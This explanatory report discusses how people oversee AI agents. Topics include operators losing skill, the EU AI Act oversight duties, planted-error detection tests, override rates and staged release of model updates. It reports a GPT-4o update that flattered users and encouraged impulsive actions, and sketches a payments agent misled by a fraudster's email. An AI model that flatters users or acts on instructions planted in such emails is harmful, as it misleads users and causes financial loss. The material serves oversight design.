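A *fallback state* is a condition that a system can enter by itself to limit harm when no person responds. For driverless cars, regulators call it a *minimal risk condition*. The NTSB quotes an Arizona order that describes it as a reasonably safe state that a car reaches after its driving system fails, "such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop". A complete stop is a poor fallback on a railway crossing, so a car needs several fallback states and a way to choose among them.

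The payments company's fallback, in effect, is to send the payment if the operator doesn't respond to an alert within an hour. That is sensible for a possible duplicate to a regular supplier, but a payment to a new account should wait until someone approves it, even if some honest suppliers are then paid late on busy days.

Separate software should trigger the fallback, because the agent won't hold the payment if it is confidently wrong and can't if it has crashed. The company should also test what happens if the operator's screen fails, because the software might treat her silence as approval.

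ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), an international technical specification, gives guidance on the *controllability* of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how a system functions. It covers observing a system's state, moving it from one state to another, and transferring control between the system and a person. It also covers the resources a transfer uses, how to handle uncertainty during a transfer, and how to test all of this.

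The attention to transfers is useful because control can be unclear while it changes hands. Suppose the operator takes over while the agent is preparing 12 payments. The payments could be missed if each leaves them to the other, or suppliers could be paid twice if both send them. The company needs a rule for who is responsible for unfinished payments, and the operator's screen should show when the agent has given up control. When she hands control back, the agent needs a record of which payments she has sent.

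Even if the company followed the specification, it would need to time a particular operator to find out whether she can take over in time.

### Losing the skill to take over

Taking over also requires someone who can do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, mostly monitoring the process and taking over when the automation fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and automation removes the routine work that gave operators practice.

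Bainbridge's argument concerns knowledge as well as manual skill. Operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall more easily what they use often. If they only watch, they lose both advantages. They may then have to take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

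At the payments company, the first operator probably spent years preparing payments. She knows that one supplier always sends two invoices for the same delivery and that another changes banks every spring. Someone hired after the company adopted the agent may know neither, and the company may not notice the difference until the agent fails.

Medicine offers some direct evidence on whether AI erodes skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of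 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The rate may have varied with the season or already been falling, or the patients may have been different. If the doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

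Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively without them. Such a habit would be just as bad for the patient, but easier to reverse.

A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doesn't require laboratory analysis.

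| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The Norwegian result weakens the case that AI quickly erodes skill, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

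AI might even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally, and concluded that AI improved the quality of trainees' later work. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented ones could explain the result.

None of these studies fully tests Bainbridge's argument. A doctor who uses AI in a colonoscopy still guides the camera and examines the bowel herself, so she keeps practising most of the task. The payments operator, who only approves finished proposals, will probably lose more skill than the doctors did, but the colonoscopy studies cannot show how much.

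### Keeping people able to intervene

*Rotation* means people take turns supervising, which gives them the breaks that helped Mackworth's observers. If the operator spends every other hour preparing payments by hand, she also gets some practice. But at each change of shift, the person who takes over doesn't know what happened in the last hour. Rotation also wouldn't have prevented the Tempe crash, since the operator was distracted from the start of the trip.

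Manual practice is the most direct remedy for loss of skill, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of it in every shift. If a payment takes ten minutes to prepare by hand, half an hour a day gives the operator about 60 payments a month. At an error rate of 1%, fewer than one of these, on average, will be a payment that the agent would get wrong. So she will stay good at ordinary payments but get almost no practice at difficult ones.

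Operators can practise intervening in *simulator drills*. The company could replay last year's fraud in a copy of its system and time how long the operator takes to pause the agent. If she needs 70 minutes, the one-hour hold is too short, even if she handles the case well. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so drills should also teach general habits, such as pausing the agent before looking for the cause.

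Drivers take back control a second faster the second time they are asked, which suggests that practice helps, although they may simply have been expecting another request. Drills are also limited because people know they are in one. Uber's operators trained on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road, but this didn't help an operator who wasn't looking. To test attention on an ordinary day, a company needs errors that people don't expect (see "Legal requirements for human oversight and tests of whether it works").

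The last remedy is for the operator to *judge before seeing the AI's answer*. A wrong suggestion, like those that misled the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, can't influence a judgement someone has already recorded. For the payments the company checks at random, the operator could enter the amount and account number from the original documents before the screen shows the agent's version. The software should keep her first answer even if she changes her mind, because it shows how well she does unaided.

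This takes longer than checking a finished proposal. If it adds a minute to each three-minute check, an operator will check 45 payments in three hours instead of 60. A driver also can't decide how to steer before the car does. But it gives the operator regular practice at the whole judgement, so for work that can wait a few minutes, it probably gives the most benefit of the four for the time it takes.

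Even a well-practised team could not do all of the agent's work. At ten minutes each, 1,000 payments would take 21 people a full day. Two people could prepare 96 in a day, so the company should decide in advance which payments to prioritise.

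## Legal requirements for human oversight and tests of whether it works

The payments company has so far decided for itself how closely to supervise its agent, but the EU's AI Act gives organisations less freedom when they use high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and Annex I covers products already subject to their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers is probably on neither list. If the company bought software to score job applicants, however, Articles 14 and 26 would apply to how people check those scores.

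### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14 mainly covers design: providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of the applicant-scoring tool might stop the tool from scoring CVs in languages it was never tested on, and instruct employers to have a person read every application it rejects.

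The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a manager who checks applicants' scores |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the tool misreads career breaks, and notices when scores suddenly fall |
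| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a high score may make an average CV look better to her |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "92" is a probability or a rank among the applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview someone the tool rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She can halt the scoring without losing applications |

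The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, overstates this requirement by describing it as prevention of automation bias. In the test-track experiments, 28% of drivers hit an object they were looking at despite explicit instructions about the automation's limits. A training certificate can show that someone has heard of automation bias, but not that she resists it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this psychological effect in a statute.

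Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs, and make sure any input data they control suits the system's purpose. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities (see "How operating experience changes technical standards"). Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law.

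Providing "necessary support" may turn out to be the article's most demanding requirement. If the tool rejects 400 applicants a day and a proper reading takes five minutes, reviewing one day's rejections takes more than 33 hours. An employer that assigns this work to one manager has not provided enough time, even if the manager is trained and has full authority. The article sets no limit on the number of cases per person and leaves employers free to organise their own resources, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much time counts as support.

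An employer still has these duties even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, require human involvement in high-risk systems but do not consider it when determining whether a system is high-risk. They also treat an agent that reads CVs and another that ranks applicants as a single system if their combined purpose is high-risk, so splitting the work between agents would not avoid the duties either.

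### The two-person rule

Article 14 is stricter about some remote biometric identification, such as face matching. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

Two reviewers may make the same mistakes even if they check a match separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if 5% of false matches are lookalikes close enough to fool everyone, and each reviewer independently confirms about one in 19 of the rest, both will confirm about 5.3%, even though each reviewer's error rate is still 10%. A second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may add even less. The rule also doesn't help people whom the system wrongly fails to match, because it applies only when someone wants to act on an identification.

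EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-reviewer rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A border officer, for example, may well have no colleague free to check a photograph. But a false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so a waiver may remove the second check for the people an error would hurt most.

### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

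The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists August 2030 for systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities.

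The amendment changed little about oversight, and National Law Review describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. The amendment softened a separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to staff in general. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Designated overseers still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

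The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. These standards matter because Article 14 sets no numerical requirements. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard to reach that stage was EN 18286, which concerns quality management.

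Human oversight is now covered by Part 3 of the European standard, prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. Older guides that tell operators to wait for EN 18229-1 therefore point to the wrong document. In February 2026, VDE still described EN 18229-1 as a future standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, the draft of Part 1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European standards body CEN, covered only logging. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry.

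The draft addresses many practical problems that Article 14 leaves open. According to DIN's table of contents, it sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on cases where no person could intervene in real time. It also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, although Article 14 mentions only awareness. For biometric identification, the draft covers ways to keep reviewers independent and to block unreviewed matches.

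All of this can change before the final version. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers its *Human oversight guideline* for use until harmonised standards exist. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) say in *AI CHAOS! 2nd Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight* that the field still lacks well-defined methods for putting the Act's requirement into practice.

### Green's objection

Better standards would not satisfy critics who think that oversight rules rest on a false assumption that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the evidence does not support this assumption and that the rules also do harm. A government agency that might have rejected a flawed algorithm can adopt it on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. When the person fails to catch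 them, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

An operator may be blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

Green also criticises laws that restrict only decisions made "solely" by machines, because an organisation can avoid them by adding a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a similar case. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. This precaution is useful because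 it forces the organisation to ask whether the tool would be acceptable if nobody caught its errors.

Green's factual premise is too broad if it means that people can never oversee these systems. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment with 131 students, participants rejected more than 70% of wrong advice. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. The tasks, displays and stakes were very different. Someone writing a rule for all high-risk systems cannot know which result a particular hospital or employer will get.

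But the argument about false reassurance applies whenever an organisation relies on a person without knowing how many errors she catches, whether or not the broad premise holds. An agency whose reviewers catch 14% of errors can have the same organisation chart, training records and stop button as one whose reviewers catch 72%.

### Requiring evidence instead of presence

The law could require evidence that oversight works, rather than mostly requiring a suitable person to do the overseeing, as it does now. Green's own proposal is close to such an evidence requirement. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to support any planned human oversight with evidence, and to submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review before adopting the algorithm. So the disagreement is about whether Article 14 can be made to work this way.

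*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while testers count how often they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately.

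Checklists are easy to complete, and some of their items are useful. EDPS's *Self-assessment checklist* (2026) includes an item on whether users' training has exercises built on known failure cases. An organisation that runs such exercises and records how many failures the trainees catch has most of what it needs to test its oversight. But organisations can complete a checklist even if their oversight doesn't work. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and organisations could justify theirs after the fact as the best possible one.

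Empirical tests cost more because designing them and interpreting the results takes expertise that small firms rarely have. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after an update or a change of staff. For some goals, there is also no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so anyone testing whether overseers catch unfair outputs must first choose one.

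Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, and adding an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. But an organisation that treats oversight as a formality will produce a checklist that leaves little doubt, and so avoid the test. It would make more sense to require the test according to the stakes. An employer whose tool suggests interview times could use only a checklist, while one whose tool rejects applicants should have to show through testing that its overseers catch wrong rejections.

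Regulators could rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for such evidence, and the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias supports that reading. But neither article expressly requires deployers to measure their overseers' detection rate, so for now Green's objection still applies to the way organisations are likely to implement the Act.

### Average accuracy and dangerous errors

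Evidence about human oversight can seem to conflict because researchers measure different things. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *error detection*, which means catching wrong outputs, from *synergy*, which means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

The best-known evidence on synergy is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. That makes sense, because someone who is less accurate than the AI but can overrule it will replace some right answers with wrong ones.

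This finding is a serious reason to doubt that adding a person will make an AI system more accurate. It is weaker evidence against oversight as a safeguard, because average accuracy weights every mistake equally. Suppose the payments agent gets 990 of 1,000 payments right and operators check all 1,000. They catch seven of the ten wrong payments but also refuse 20 correct ones.

| | Agent alone | Agent with operators |
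|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments sent | 10 | 3 |
| Correct payments refused | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.7% |
| Loss, at $1,000 for each wrong payment and $5 for each wrong refusal | $10,000 | $3,100 |

The operators have lowered accuracy, but they have saved the company $6,900, or $4,900 after paying for 1,000 checks at $2 each. If a wrong payment cost only $100, the company would lose $1,000 by using the agent alone, which is less than the $2,000 cost of the checks. To decide whether to keep the operators, the company therefore needs to know what each kind of mistake costs as well as how the operators affect accuracy.

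In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

This may be partly because managers see one applicant at a time, as radiologists read one scan at a time, and so cannot notice a pattern across cases. An employer can still test whether its managers correct a biased tool. It could prepare 100 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and send the two versions to different managers, or to the same manager several weeks apart. Suppose that both versions get the same decision in 70 pairs, only the man gets an interview in 22, and only the woman does in 8. If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen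 by chance less than 2% of the time. The employer should then compare this result with the tool's own recommendations. If those also split 22 to 8, the managers are correcting none of the bias. In that case the employer should fix the tool, because managers with more training would still see only one application at a time.

### Planting known errors

The payments company needs a test of this kind for its own operator, because ordinary records won't show an error she misses until a supplier complains. In a well-established airport security test, software inserts images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray pictures of real bags during normal work. The software records whether the screener flags each image, and if she does, it shows her a message that the threat was artificial. Since the airport knows where the threats were, it can calculate a detection rate.

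The company could do the same by placing one wrong payment a day among the 160 that the operator checks. She should know that the company plants errors, but not when it does so or which payments are planted. After she decides on a payment, the screen shows whether it was a test, which gives her the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

Suppose she catches 35 of 50 planted errors over 50 working days. Her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81% by the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples. Under the expected-cost rule, a 70% detection rate makes a check worth its $2 if an error would cost more than $286. That threshold rises to about $357 at the lower end of the interval and falls to about $247 at the upper end. Fifty planted errors are therefore enough for deciding which payments to check. The test takes two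 and a half hours of her time, or about $100, plus the work of preparing the errors.

A test of 50 planted errors is much less useful for spotting change. If the reviewer's true detection rate fell from 70% to 50%, two such tests would miss the fall nearly half the time. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the company would have to plant about 320 errors.

The total can also conceal the result that matters most. Suppose the 50 errors were of three kinds.

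| Planted error | Caught | Loss if a real one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced decimal point | 19 of 20 | $200 |
| Duplicate payment | 12 of 15 | $200 |
| Fraudster's account number | 4 of 15 | $5,000 |

She caught 70% of the errors, but if they had been real, she would have prevented only 32% of the loss. She caught 27% of the 15 frauds, and the interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 52%. Even at the top of that range, nearly half the frauds would get through. Before giving her more training, the company should add the date and source of recent account changes to her screen, then repeat the test for fraud alone.

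For this reason, a company should report detection rates by type of error. To give a single figure, it has to weight each type by how often it occurs in practice. Real frauds are probably rarer than 15 errors in 50, a number the company chose only to have enough errors to count.

### Making the test realistic

A planted error should enter at the point where a real one would. If the company simply changes the amount on the operator's screen, it tests only whether she can compare two numbers. To test whether she would catch a fraud like last year's, the company has to recreate the email, the change to the supplier's file and the invoice that followed. She may then discover that the screen never showed her the email.

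The test must also be unable to cause the harm it imitates. Separate software should hold every planted payment, even if she approves it, and remove false account numbers from the supplier's file afterwards. Otherwise, a test number left in the file could later make a correct invoice look wrong or a wrong one look correct.

Planting errors changes the work being tested. Her 160 daily payments contain an average of 1.6 real errors, so planting one a day raises the number she encounters by more than 60%. People are better at finding things that turn up often, so her measured detection rate is probably somewhat too high. Planting four a day would finish the test in less than three weeks, but the result would be less accurate because most of the errors she saw would be artificial.

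She may also learn to recognise the tests, for instance because they always involve the same few suppliers, so the company should be suspicious of a sudden rise in her detection rate. The company can also plant only errors that somebody has thought of, a limit that Bainbridge pointed out for simulated faults, so a detection rate of 90% on last year's frauds is weak evidence that she would catch a new kind.

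The results are easy to misuse against the operator. If she misses 15 of 50 errors because she has only 90 seconds for each payment, disciplining her will not fix the cause and may lead her to refuse everything that looks slightly odd. The company should examine the screen, the workload and the agent before it examines her performance, and it should never draw conclusions from a single miss.

The test should also record how long she took to stop the payment and whether she corrected it properly, because noticing an error doesn't help if she acts too late.

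### Counting false alarms

An operator who refused every payment would catch all 50 planted errors, so the company also has to measure the share of correct payments she stops. It doesn't need to plant anything for this, because someone investigates each payment she refuses and finds out whether it was correct. In 50 days she checks about 7,920 correct payments. If she wrongly stops 158 of them, her false-alarm rate is about 2%.

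Suppose a colleague does the same job, catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly stops 20% of correct payments. On an average day with 160 payments, the first operator catches 1.1 real errors and stops three correct payments, while the colleague catches 1.3 real errors and stops 32 correct payments. Investigating the colleague's false alarms takes more than three hours at six minutes each.

*Signal detection theory*, which grew out of research on radar, separates how well someone can tell right from wrong payments from how readily he or she refuses one. Its usual measure of the first is

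d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The first operator scores 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.6. Her colleague scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. He catches more errors only because he refuses far more payments, and he is worse at telling the two apart. If she became as suspicious as he is, she would probably catch well over 90%.

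That doesn't settle which of them the company should prefer. For payments to new accounts, where a miss may cost $5,000 and a false alarm leads to a phone call, the company may want her to refuse more readily, and it can ask her to do so. But her ability to tell good payments from bad depends more on her knowledge and on what the screen shows.

### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations measure none of this and instead look at the *override rate*, the share of the system's outputs that people change or reject. It is easy to collect, and auditors may take a rate above zero as proof that someone is paying attention.

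Like the acceptance rate for Claude Code, the override rate means little by itself. Suppose the agent makes ten errors in every 1,000 payments that the operator checks. She catches 70% of the errors and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the correct payments, so she overrides about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. A few months later, the rate has dropped to 0.7%.

| | Before | The agent has improved | The operator has stopped looking closely |
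|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 payments | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct payments refused | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Errors missed | 3 | 1 | 8 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewer is missing more errors. In the first case the company could reduce the checks, and in the second it is sending almost three times as many wrong payments as before. Planted errors would show whether the reviewer's detection rate had fallen, and a careful second check of a random sample would show whether the agent had improved.

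Setting a target for the override rate makes it a less useful measure of oversight. An operator who must override 2% of payments can do so by refusing the ones that are quickest to explain, and an operator who must stay below 1% will let doubtful payments through near the end of the month. A change in the override rate is still a good reason to investigate, particularly in the week after an update to the agent.

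## Approving changes to AI systems already in use

The payments company's measurements, including the agent's error rate and the operator's detection rate, apply to one version of the agent under one set of conditions. Once the agent changes, some may no longer hold. The company needs a way to decide which changes to accept and how closely people should check the agent afterwards.

### What can change

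An update to the model is the most obvious change, but five other kinds can matter as much.

| What changes | Example from the payments company | Why people overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer updates the language model on a Tuesday night | Nobody at the company made the change |
| Instructions | A manager tells the agent to pay early if a supplier offers a discount | It is one line of text |
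| Tools | The agent gets access to the mailbox where suppliers write | The tool only reads |
| Data | The company adds 400 suppliers from the competitor it bought | No code changes |
| Conditions of use | More invoices arrive in Polish | Nobody decided it |
| Level of supervision | The agent may correct bank details without approval for payments under $500 | It saves the operator a few phone calls a day |

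The conditions of use can change while the software stays the same. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot use its adverse-event database to detect an AI system's gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event. As Waymo's fleet grew, its confirmation rule became outdated in a similar way.

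Each change in the table is defensible on its own, and someone approved each one, but nobody approved their combined effect, which is that a stranger's email can trigger a payment. Together, the changes make the earlier bank-details fraud easier. If the fraudster's email also offers a discount for early payment, the agent may send $450 before anyone looks.

Small losses in accuracy can also add up. Suppose the company accepts any update whose error rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above that of the version it replaces. Five updates that each add 0.2 points would all pass and together raise the error rate from 1% to 2%. If the company also compared every update with the version it first approved, using the same limit, it would reject the second update.

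The volume of AI-written changes makes this harder to control. One practitioner told Stolze and Strässle that reviewing code by hand takes three to four times as long as the AI takes to write it. Automated checks can enforce a rule such as "the agent may not edit its own spending limits", but they would not have caught the fraud above, because no single change broke a rule.

### Releasing an update in stages

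Suppose the model's developer offers a new version that reads invoices better. The company can switch to it in stages, and decide in advance which results will lead it to continue to the next stage and which will lead it to stop.

| Stage | What the company does | Continue if | Stop or reverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the change | Writes down what will change, what should improve and what must stay the same | A named person approves the statement | The update bundles several unrelated changes |
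| Run old tests | Gives the new version 2,000 saved invoices, including every serious past error | It makes no more errors than the current version or the first approved one | It falls for a past fraud |
| Run in shadow | Lets both versions process every payment for five days, while only the current one can send money | People have examined every difference, and the new version is no worse for any kind of payment | It would have paid a wrong account |
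| Release to a small share | Gives the new version 50 randomly chosen payments a day for ten days, and checks them all | The operator finds fewer than eight errors | She finds eight, or a single payment to a wrong account |
| Widen | Moves to 250 payments a day for a week, then to all of them | The error rate in the random sample stays within its limit | The error rate goes over the limit |

The shadow stage requires little human attention because software compares the two versions and people look only at the differences. The new version needs its own copy of the supplier database. Otherwise it could change an account number in the live database, and the current version would then pay that account. A shadow run cannot show how suppliers would react to the new version's actions, which is one reason to follow it with a small release.

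The limit of eight errors is based on how many an operator can expect to find among the 500 payments the new version handles in ten days. If its error rate is 1%, the same as the old version's, it makes about five errors, and an operator who catches 70% of them finds 3.5 on average. She would find eight or more by chance about 3% of the time. If the error rate has tripled, she finds 10.5 on average, and eight or more about 82% of the time. So the company will rarely reject a good update at this stage, but it will let nearly one in five updates that triple the error rate through to the next stage. Checking 50 payments a day takes two and a half hours, so a larger and more reliable test would need another person.

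The company should compare the new version with the old one on invoices from the same days. If it used the old version's figures from last month instead, a seasonal rush of unusual invoices could make a good update look bad. It should also set the limits before it sees any results, because people who have worked on an update for weeks can usually find a reason not to count an error that would put it over the limit.

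Reversing a change also takes preparation. The company has to keep the old version working, which may depend on how long the developer continues to offer it, and someone should practise switching back. Switching back does not recover money already paid out, which is a reason to keep the first release small.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI already had most of these stages when it released a flawed update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

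The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI approved the update based on the test results and user feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

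| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI reversed the update quickly once it recognised the problem. The change of instructions was a useful stopgap because it took effect before the full reversal could. But the release had gone from a small test to everyone in about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so holding the release at 1% over the weekend would have kept the update from nearly all of them.

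A slower release would have helped only if somebody had looked at different evidence, because the small test had already failed to reveal the problem. This may be partly because the test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test that relies on the same ratings shows an improvement. The payments company would make this mistake if it trained its agent on the operator's approvals and then judged the new version by how often she approved its payments.

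The same problem arises when one AI model grades another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses medical systems that developers improve using a language model as a judge, and proposes that manufacturers back any change chosen this way with an independent clinical evaluation. Using a different model as the judge may not be independent enough, because judges from different model families made the same errors in research the paper cites. Much of that research has not yet been peer reviewed.

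OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if it can measure them only roughly and other metrics look good. It may have applied such a standard in September 2026, when, according to the Wall Street Journal, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The developer loses time and money by stopping a model at that stage, but no customer depends on it yet.

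### The FDA's predetermined change plan

Regulators face the same problem as companies, but it is harder for them because someone outside the organisation has to approve the change. Manufacturers may leave a worse version of a medical device in use for months if every update needs a new application, but if no update needs one, the device soon differs from the one the regulator approved.

When a manufacturer first applies to the FDA for authorisation, it can include a *predetermined change control plan* that describes future changes to the device. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The payments examples show what an equivalent plan might contain.

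| Part | What it contains | What the payments company might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retrain the invoice reader every three months; add Polish invoices |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 2,000 invoices that the developers have never seen; reject the update if it makes more than 20 errors |
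| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect | Polish invoices may bring in new suppliers, for whom the agent has no payment history |

Several of the recommendations deal with gradual drift. The manufacturer should test each new version against both the original device and the previous version. If a change misses its pass mark and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. Under this rule, the payments company could plan to make the agent read invoices more accurately, but it would need a new approval to let the agent negotiate with suppliers.

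A manufacturer can also plan updates that install automatically or differ between hospitals. The FDA will consider these, but it says automatic updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. A change outside the plan, or one made differently from how the plan describes, will probably need a new application.

The guidance is not binding. The latest version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. Neither version was written with language-model judges in mind. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, FDA asked in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI how to evaluate a supervisory agent that is itself a machine, but did not say what evidence a change needs if a model selected it.

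### One device that changed under a plan

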